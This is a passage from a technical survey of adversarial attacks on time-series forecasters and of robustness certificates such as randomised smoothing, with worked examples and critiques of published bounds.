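Su and colleagues define Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations, which give the value vₜ recorded at time t a single perturbation pₜ in every window that contains it. They limit its size to a percentage of the value:

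|pₜ| ≤ ε × |vₜ|

In the main experiments ε is 0.1, so each reading can change by up to 10%. This limit is the same wherever the reading appears in the window but, like the |x| factor in ASAT, it depends on the zero point of the measurements.

Their attack works on the whole test series at once and repeats these steps ten times:

1. Add the current perturbations to the series and cut it into windows.
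2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each window.
3. For each reading, sum the gradients from all the windows that contain it.
4. Rescale this sum and add it to a running total from earlier rounds, which steadies the direction of the attack.
5. Move the reading by 1% of its value in the direction given by the sign of the running total, and clip the overall change to 10%.

In the two-window example, the summed gradients are (−0.16, −0.32, −0.48, 0.96), and their signs give the best consistent attack in a single step. Each round of the method needs one pass through the network per window, as in ordinary projected gradient descent.

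The printed formula for step 5 multiplies the sign by the reading itself, not by its absolute value, so a negative reading would move in the direction that lowers the loss. This may only be a slip in the notation, but if the code does the same, the attack is weaker than it should be on data with negative values.

Su and colleagues attacked four forecasters of different designs (FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer), each of which used 96 readings to forecast the next 96. For comparison, they adapted eight existing attacks so that each reading shared by several windows received the perturbation from one of those windows, chosen at random. The table shows the rise in mean squared error.

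| Dataset | Summed gradients, average | Summed gradients, range over models | Strongest adapted attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETT (electricity transformers) | 10.9% | 8.1% to 13.8% | 6.4% |
| Electricity consumption | 25.7% | 14.8% to 55.6% | 8.4% |
| Road traffic | 9.5% | 4.0% to 15.5% | 3.1% |

The random choice puts the older attacks at a disadvantage, because neighbouring readings can receive changes chosen for windows that need opposite changes. Using the most common direction among the windows would have been a fairer way to adapt them. Still, summing the gradients clearly helps. On ETT with SegRNN, one round did nearly as well as ten, so most of the advantage there seems to come from the summing rather than the repeated steps.

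### How much consistency weakens an attack

Su and colleagues also ran the older attacks without the consistency requirement, using TimesNet on the traffic data. The fast gradient sign method raised the error by 86%, and the strongest attack raised it by 105%. The consistent attack raised the error by 15.5%, and the fast gradient sign method with random choices raised it by only 3.8%. A better search might find a stronger consistent attack, but the gap is large.

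A linear forecaster shows what the gap depends on. Under a small L-infinity budget, attacking a window separately raises its squared error by about 2ε × |error| × the sum of the absolute weights. In a consistent attack, the demands of different windows on the same reading partly cancel. If the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected rise shrinks by this factor:

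Euclidean length of the weights / sum of the absolute weights

For the weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6), the factor is 0.65. For a simple average of 96 readings, it is about 0.10.

Real errors are often not independent. If the level of a series jumps and the forecasts stay too low for weeks, the attacker's best changes with positive weights have the same direction in every window, so requiring consistency does not weaken the attack. Long horizons also make the errors of neighbouring windows similar, because two 96-step forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their target values.

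On ETT with SegRNN, every attack that Su and colleagues tested became weaker as the window grew from 48 to 120 readings. They attribute this to the extra context making forecasts more stable. Another possible reason is that each perturbation has to work in more windows. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues lengthened the context of foundation models, attacks became stronger, but the attack budget also grew with the window.

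Consistent perturbations also transferred better between models. On ETT, those computed on one model raised the error of the other three by 6.5% on average, compared with 4.3% for the best adapted attack. Summing over many windows may average out patterns specific to one window or model.

### Acting before the outcome is known

The attack of Su and colleagues is consistent, but nobody could carry it out in real time. It chooses the change to each reading using every window that contains that reading, along with the true outcomes for those windows, which extend up to 191 steps into the future.

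In *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) study attacks on streaming data, where an attacker who waits longer sees more of the data but has fewer readings left to alter. For example, a trader who wants to mislead a rival's model can manipulate future prices but not past ones. Gong and colleagues trained a network to imitate an ordinary attack, which sees the whole series, using only the data that had already arrived.

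*Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (Joe, Shin and Hamm, 2022) studies networks that produce an output at every step and carry a memory of earlier inputs. The attacker predicts the next few inputs, plans perturbations for the current and predicted inputs, applies only the perturbation for the current input, and plans again when the next input arrives. On classification tasks, this achieved on average 98% of the success rate of an attacker who knew the future inputs. Replacing the predictions with randomly chosen past inputs still gave 93% of the success rate of the predictive attack. For a building's electricity use, planning took about 0.05 seconds, well within the ten minutes between readings.

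These attackers steered the network towards outputs they had chosen, so they only had to guess the future inputs. An attacker who wants to maximise the forecasting error has a harder task, because the most harmful direction depends on the true outcome.

### Measured effects on network capacity forecasts

*On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters* (Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, 2026) tests an attack designed for this harder task. The forecasters use the latest six traffic readings to estimate how much capacity a mobile network should reserve for the next interval. Reserving too little breaks the operator's service agreements, so the loss is about 1 for any shortfall. When the network reserves too much, the loss is roughly equal to the excess.

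The attacker can change only the newest reading, by generating extra traffic or disconnecting devices that they control. In each interval, the attacker estimates the next traffic value and runs the model with the reading unchanged, raised by ε and lowered by ε. They then apply whichever option gives the highest loss against the estimate. The change stays in the series, so after six intervals the whole window may consist of altered readings.

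The table shows the results for changes of 10% of peak traffic and fairly accurate estimates of the next value.

| Data | Loss before | Loss under attack | Shortfalls before | Shortfalls under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, every ten minutes | 0.13 | 0.31 | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| ITU 5G data, hourly | 0.13 | 0.23 | 2.3% | 4.4% |

The attack moved the forecasts by similar amounts in the two datasets, 20.8% in Milan and 17.2% in the ITU data. It did more damage in Milan mainly because more of the forecasts there were just above the true traffic, where a small decrease causes a shortfall. The damage therefore depended on the consequences of errors as well as on the model's sensitivity.

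In Milan, an attacker who knew the next value could raise the loss to 3.1 times its normal level, compared with 2.4 times for an attacker with good estimates. Assuming perfect knowledge overstated the increase by about half. Even the lower figure may overstate what a real attacker could do, because Miermont and colleagues simulated the estimates by adding unbiased noise to the true future values, and a real forecasting model with the same average error could be biased.

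After the attack stopped, its effect was greatest on the next forecast, still noticeable on the one after, and then faded as the altered readings left the window. Miermont and colleagues chose each change only for the damage it would do to the next forecast. An attacker who considered all six affected forecasts might spread the damage more evenly.

INTARG, an attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, targets time steps with unusually wide prediction intervals. It also limits the attacker's memory to a rolling buffer of recent data. The reported 2.42-fold increase in error is relative to an attack that ignores interval widths, not to the error on clean data. This advantage shrank as the perturbation limit grew. On household power data, the selective version of an iterated attack produced 2.17 times the error of the non-selective version at a limit of 0.05, but only 1.08 times at 0.15.

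Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues do not say whether a falsified reading keeps its false value in later windows. If it reverts to its true value, the attacker must still be able to change past readings, even though the attack runs on a stream.

### What consistency would change in training

Attacking each training window separately allows the same reading to take a different false value in every window. These attacks include all the ones that keep each reading's false value consistent, so the training is conservative, but it may sacrifice clean accuracy to resist attacks that can't happen. The same issue arises for networks that label many nodes in one graph. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) obtains much stronger guarantees for these networks by requiring the attacker to use a single altered graph against all the predictions.

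Whether the separate attack is too strong depends on which forecasts matter. If an operator acts on every hourly forecast and cares about the average error, the attacker has to compromise between windows. If the attacker wants to spoil only one forecast, such as the one that determines tomorrow's electricity purchases, they can devote every change to that window, though they still need to plan the changes as the readings arrive.

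Requiring attacks to be consistent across time also changes the penalty that training imposes. For a linear forecaster, separate L-infinity attacks penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values, as the lasso does. If the errors are independent, consistent attacks with a small limit instead penalise the Euclidean length of the weights, as separate L2 attacks do. Training would then shrink the weights of useless time steps but rarely set them to exactly zero.

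A consistent budget is awkward to use because it links training examples. Trainers usually shuffle the windows, so those that share a reading tend to land in different batches. Trainers could keep some of these windows together by batching consecutive windows, then sum the gradients within each batch. But a batch of 32 consecutive 96-step windows contains at most a third of the windows that include a given reading from the middle of the series, so the attack would miss many of the conflicts between windows. Consecutive windows are also very similar, so each model update is less representative of the whole series.

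Another option is to store one perturbation for every reading in the training series and update it whenever a batch includes that reading. This takes far less memory than storing a separate perturbation for every window, but the stored values would lag behind the model as it changes.

ASAT's adaptive scales would also need revision, because they depend on the gradients in each window, so the same reading can have a different limit each time it appears. Summing the gradients over all the windows that contain a reading, then dividing by the largest ratio in the whole series, would give that reading a single limit.

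### The closest training methods

There appears to be no published method for training a forecaster with a budget that is consistent across windows. Su and colleagues leave defence to future work.

Anand and Pappas come closest in their stated objective, which minimises the average error under the worst undetected attack on the entire series, so all the windows share one attack sequence. But their algorithm selects 1,000 windows, about 3% of the training data, attacks each separately and fine-tunes the model on the results. If they selected the windows at random, a typical reading would appear in two or three of them, possibly with conflicting changes.

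Their main test could not show whether requiring consistency across time matters. It used 50 windows of 84 hours each, spread evenly over a year so that they started about 175 hours apart. No two windows shared a reading, so attacks on different windows could not conflict.

The robustness results are also mixed. On electricity data, the reported improvement of about 10% is in the ratio of error under attack to attack size, which was 0.35 for the model trained against a detector and 0.39 for one trained with ordinary input limits. On river flow, fine-tuning cut the mean absolute error under attack from 12.06 to 10.10, but it cut the clean error more, from 10.62 to 7.35, so the attack added more error after fine-tuning than before.

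Miermont and colleagues trained models on a consistently altered series to find out whether an attack would contaminate later updates, and measured the loss on clean data. With changes of 20% of peak traffic, random alterations raised the loss by 0.25, while attacks based on good estimates raised it by 0.02. With changes of 10%, the increases were 0.10 and 0.06, respectively. Random changes did harm here, but in experiments by Liu, Park and colleagues, training with random noise improved forecasts on clean data.

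The small increase at 20% suggests that models can be trained on consistent attacks without losing much clean accuracy. But Miermont and colleagues computed the perturbations against the original models and did not update them during retraining, whereas adversarial training would have. They also did not attack the retrained models, so their results don't show whether retraining made the models more robust.

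## Robustness guarantees for budgets spread over time

A forecaster that withstands every attack researchers try may still fail against a stronger one, so attack experiments give only a lower bound on the worst case. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change the model's output by more than a stated amount, which is therefore an upper bound on the worst case.

The two bounds are equal for a linear forecaster, such as the running example with weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6), because the worst case has an exact formula. Neural networks have no such formula, so their certificates are usually looser.

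### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs. With f as the original model, the smoothed model is

g(x) = average of f(x + e), where e is normal noise with standard deviation σ at every input

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a typical neural network, so in practice it is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, as *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) explains. Certificates based on such estimates hold only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

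Smoothing works because the noise partly hides the perturbation. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two overlapping clouds, and the more they overlap, the less the averages can differ. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, show that the total variation distance between the clouds, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is

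ψ(‖δ‖) = erf(‖δ‖ / (2√2 σ)) = 2Φ(‖δ‖ / (2σ)) − 1

Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, erf is the error function and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the model's output always lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most ψ. The value of ψ is 0.04 for a perturbation of length σ/10, 0.38 for one of length σ and 0.87 for one of length 3σ.

Without a limit on the output, smoothing may not make a forecaster any less sensitive. For example, averaging a linear forecaster over noise gives back the same forecaster, because the noise cancels out.

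Forecasting certificates also differ in what they compare the output with. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) centres its certificate on the model's own prediction, which is available as soon as the model runs, but a stable forecast can still be wrong. *TrajRS* (2026), which covers pedestrian path prediction, instead certifies that a prediction stays within a safe distance of the true path. This is closer to what users care about, but nobody can check it until the true path is known.

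### Guarantees for forecast distributions

Yoon and colleagues applied smoothing to forecasters that predict a probability distribution. Their method draws each sample forecast from a fresh noisy copy of the window. For each future time step, they measure the effect of a perturbation by the 1-Wasserstein distance between the forecast distributions with and without it. For a single forecast value, this distance is the average gap between matching quantiles.

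For very small perturbations, they prove that the distance is at most

(‖δ‖/σ) × ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

where G is the distribution function of the smoothed forecast and φ is the standard normal density. If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the integral equals s and the bound is ‖δ‖ × s/σ.

For the linear forecaster above, input noise gives the forecast a standard deviation of 0.65σ, so the bound is 0.65‖δ‖, the exact worst case. The bound becomes looser if the model also predicts a standard deviation of its own. If that standard deviation is 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the bound rises to 1.19‖δ‖, although the model is no more sensitive than before.

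Yoon and colleagues extend the guarantee to perturbations of any size, but with a much larger constant. If all forecasts lie between −B and B, the constant in their proof is B/σ times the average length of a standard normal noise vector, which is about 9.8 for a 96-step window. Two forecasts in this range cannot differ by more than 2B, so the bound is uninformative once ‖δ‖ exceeds about 0.2σ. Using ψ instead gives a bound of 2B × ψ(‖δ‖), which is 0.16B at ‖δ‖ = 0.2σ and does not grow with the length of the window.

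Another of their results covers an attacker who falsifies only newly arrived readings. It measures the perturbation as the gap between those readings and the model's earlier forecasts of them, and adds noise only to the new readings. Later forecasts change by at most a constant times this gap, but the constant can grow quickly along the horizon. If each forecast can change by half the combined change in the readings and forecasts it depends on, the argument in the proof gives a constant of 0.5 for the first forecast, 0.75 for the second and more than 5,000 for the twenty-fourth.

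Liu, Park and colleagues, whose adversarial training for several related series appeared earlier, also proved a smoothing guarantee. They bound the change in the probability that all d series fall below any chosen set of thresholds:

largest change in probability ≤ √d × ‖δ‖/σ

Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the changes to all series at all time steps. In the experiments, d was 10 and σ was 0.1, so the bound reaches 1 when ‖δ‖ is about 0.032. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the theorem is uninformative for larger perturbations. Spread evenly over ten series and 96 time steps, a perturbation of length 0.032 changes each reading by about 0.001. The attacks in the experiments could change a reading by up to half of the largest past value.

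The factor √d is unnecessary because the probability lies between 0 and 1, so ψ applies directly. At ‖δ‖ = 0.032, ψ gives a bound of about 0.13.

Both papers' experiments measure the error under particular attacks, so they don't test how tight these guarantees are. Yoon and colleagues found that smoothing usually helped against moderate and large attacks but sometimes made forecasts slightly worse under small ones. Liu, Park and colleagues smoothed a model they had already trained with noise. Against their probabilistic attack on up to nine series, smoothing cut the quantile loss from 0.514 to 0.275 on Wikipedia page views but raised it from 0.814 to 0.892 on electricity.

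### Noise shaped like the budget

An L2 certificate covers any division of the budget among time steps, including placing it all on one reading. It treats all time steps alike because the noise has the same standard deviation at each one. If the noise at step t instead has standard deviation αₜσ, dividing each reading by αₜ makes the noise equal again, and the same proof covers the rescaled budget ‖δ/α‖ ≤ η. The proof therefore works for any positive scales fixed in advance, including scales that shrink for older readings. Yoon and colleagues point out that the readings can also be transformed in other ways, for example into frequencies, which would allow separate limits for slow and fast patterns.

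Scales computed from the input are harder to certify. In both forecasting papers, the noise is proportional to each reading. If σ is 0.5, a reading of 10 gets noise with a standard deviation of 5. An attacker who raises the reading to 11 also raises the standard deviation to 5.5. The theorem assumes that the standard deviation stays at 5, so it does not strictly cover the smoothed models in the experiments. Adaptive scales have the same problem, and it is more complicated because the attacker can also change the gradients.

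The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one set of fixed noise scales over another, but accuracy might. Suppose the linear forecaster uses a single noisy copy of each window. Noise with standard deviation σ at every step adds 0.42σ² to its expected squared error, and 0.36σ² of this comes from the newest step. Halving the standard deviation there cuts the added error to 0.15σ², but also halves the change to the newest reading that the certificate covers. As in training, protection increases error most at the step where an attack does the most damage.

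### An average budget over a stream

Kumar and colleagues let the attacker spread the budget over a whole stream of data. The attacker may change some items a lot and others not at all, provided the average size of the changes is at most ε. At each step, a model makes a prediction from the latest w items, and a score between 0 and 1 measures how good the prediction is. The defender adds random noise to each item once, instead of averaging over many noisy copies.

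The proof that this limits the damage has three steps:

1. Replace the items in a window with their altered versions one at a time. Replacing item j changes the expected score by at most ψ(dⱼ), where dⱼ is the size of the change to that item. The score for the window therefore changes by at most the sum of these terms.
2. Average over the stream. Each item appears in at most w windows, so the average score changes by at most w times the average of ψ(dⱼ).
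3. Use the fact that ψ is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly. The average of ψ(dⱼ) is then at most ψ of the average change.

The result is

change in average performance ≤ w × ψ(ε)

The bound does not depend on the length of the stream, but it weakens quickly as the window length w grows. If ε is a tenth of the noise standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) is 0.0399 and the bound is 0.20 for w = 5. The score cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative from w = 26, where it passes 1. At w = 96 it reaches 3.8, and ε would have to be about σ/190 to bring it back to 0.20.

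Comparing whole windows instead of replacing items one at a time gives a slightly sharper bound, ψ(wε). Much of the bound's weakness comes from letting the attacker distribute the perturbation unevenly. If the attacker can change each item by at most ε, the perturbation in each window has length at most √w × ε, and the bound is ψ(√w × ε). The table gives all three bounds for ε = σ/10.

| Window length | Average budget, published bound | Average budget, whole windows | Limit of ε on every item |
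|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 26 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 96 | 3.83 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

With an average budget and a 96-step window, an attacker can change one value in every 96 by 9.6σ and leave the rest unchanged. Every full window then contains one altered value, and the change is far too large for the noise to mask. Adding a maximum change per time step prevents this, which is a good reason to use both limits.

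Limits that decay with age give an even smaller bound. With exponential decay at γ = 0.9, the L2 norm of the perturbation is at most 2.3ε for a window of any length, and the bound is about 0.09. But this budget excludes many realistic attacks, because the error in a falsified reading can soon exceed the limit as the limit shrinks.

Kumar and colleagues prove the same bound whether an attacker changes each item once or can change it differently in every window, so their certificate is no tighter when changes must be consistent across windows. In their experiments, attacks on each window separately were much stronger than attacks that changed each item once, and brought performance closer to the certified minimum.

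Those experiments were on spoken numbers and physical activity, not forecasting, and the main ones used only two items per window. Each item was a block of 4,000 audio samples or 250 readings from six motion-sensor channels. Forecasters could use blocks too. For example, a model that forecasts once a day from four days of hourly data has a window of four daily items. If each hourly reading changes by σ/10, each daily item changes by 0.49σ, and the bound is 0.77 instead of 3.83.

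The theorem also does not apply directly to squared error, which has no upper limit. Forecasting errors would first have to be converted to a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of forecasts within 5% of the outcome.

The smoothing noise also makes predictions less accurate. The activity data had a standard deviation of 1, while the noise had a standard deviation of 4 to 10. A classifier can average out much of this noise over hundreds of readings, but a forecaster that relies mainly on the latest value cannot. In the running example, an equal L-infinity attack of 0.1 raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.36. Noise with σ = 1, ten times the size of the attack, would raise the expected squared error to 0.67 even without an attack.

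### Certified limits for each input

Smoothing starts with a given budget and bounds the damage that a perturbation within it can do. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher instead require the classification to stay unchanged and look for the largest budget that guarantees this. They maximise the product of the perturbation limits for the individual inputs, which is proportional to the volume of the certified box.

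Their algorithm passes the limits through the network layer by layer, replacing each curved activation function with a pair of parallel lines that enclose it. This gives a guaranteed range for each class's score. It then adjusts the limits by following the gradient, while requiring the lowest possible score for the correct class to stay above the highest possible score for any other class. If the final limits break this condition, the algorithm shrinks them all by 1% at a time until they satisfy it.

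On one image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the largest certified limit for an adversarially trained network was 0.0568 when every pixel had the same limit. When each pixel had its own limit, the geometric mean of the certified limits rose to 0.1462. For a network with ordinary training, the increase was only from 0.0402 to 0.0450. Averaged over the test set, the values rose from 0.0507 to 0.1404 for the adversarially trained network and from 0.0309 to 0.0350 for the network with ordinary training.

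A box with a higher geometric mean can still have a lower limit at some inputs. For the linear forecaster, the largest box found earlier has limits of (0.25, 0.25, 0.125, 0.042). Its geometric mean is 0.134, compared with 0.1 for equal limits, but its limit on the newest step is only 0.042. Maximising volume also favours models with unused inputs, because the limits on those inputs can grow with little reduction in the others.

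The adversarially trained network was trained with a budget of 0.1 for every pixel, yet some of its certified limits were as high as 0.4. An equal training budget can therefore produce a model with very unequal tolerances, which weakens the case for choosing training scales to match a finished model's sensitivities.

The pattern of limits was also similar from image to image. For the adversarially trained network, the average cosine similarity between the limits for two images was 0.996, where 1 means exactly proportional. If the same holds for forecasters, one fixed profile over the window might capture most of what adaptive scales are meant to capture. But MNIST digits sit in the middle of a blank background, which probably makes the pattern unusually stable. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher also tested only classifiers.

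### Certificates under time warping

All these guarantees compare readings at the same time step. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate based on dynamic time warping, which aligns two series before comparing them. Its models are anomaly detectors, which give each window a score and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

One version of smoothing takes the median score over the noisy copies instead of the mean. After a perturbation of length r, the median stays between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original noisy scores. For r = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the 31st percentile is above the threshold, no perturbation of that length can cancel the alarm. The bound holds even if the scores have no limit, so it would also suit forecasts. For a linear forecaster, it gives the exact worst case.

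The method then converts the Euclidean radius r into a warping distance. It draws an envelope around each reading, from the lowest to the highest value within a few time steps. The Keogh lower bound, a standard shortcut for warping distances, counts only the parts of an altered series that fall outside this envelope. Changes inside the envelope may add nothing to the warping distance, so the Euclidean certificate has to be large enough to cover them all.

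For the window (1, 2, 2, 4), with warping of up to one step, the readings can move by up to 1, 1, 2 and 2 before leaving the envelope. The Euclidean length of these changes, R, is √10, or about 3.16. If r is smaller than R, the method certifies nothing. In a flat window, R is zero, so the conversion does not weaken the guarantee. A warping budget therefore allows much larger changes where the series is steep or volatile.

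When r exceeds R, the argument supports a warping radius of r − R. The published formula is larger:

√(M² + r² − R²) − M

where M is the largest distance that any one reading can move within its envelope. This would be right if the attacker had to leave the envelope at only one time step, but leaving it slightly at many steps can be cheaper.

The series 1, 2, ..., 101 shows the error. With warping of up to one step and r = 11, the formula gives a radius of 3.58. Moving every value one step earlier, keeping the last value in place, and then adding 0.1 to all of them produces a series at a warping distance of 1.49, which is within that radius. But its Euclidean distance from the original is just over 11, so it is outside the region that smoothing protects. The correct radius from this argument is 0.95.

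The radii reported in the experiments may therefore be too large. The share of windows with a non-zero radius is unaffected, because both formulas give a positive radius whenever r exceeds R. That share ranged from 11% to nearly 100%, depending on the dataset and detector.

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues also attacked the detectors with a warping budget of 1.0, larger than the average certified radius. They measured performance with the F1-score, which combines missed anomalies and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. On one dataset, it was 0.948 with their defence and 0.761 with an existing smoothing defence. The warping certificate cannot explain this difference, because the method computes the radius after smoothing and the radius does not affect the alarms. The median or the denoising step they added is a more likely cause.

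A similar certificate would be hard to use in forecasting. In the earlier comparison of altered windows, a rise that came one step early had a warping distance of zero but changed the linear forecast by 0.40. No warping certificate for this model, whatever its radius, could therefore guarantee that the forecast changes by less than 0.40.
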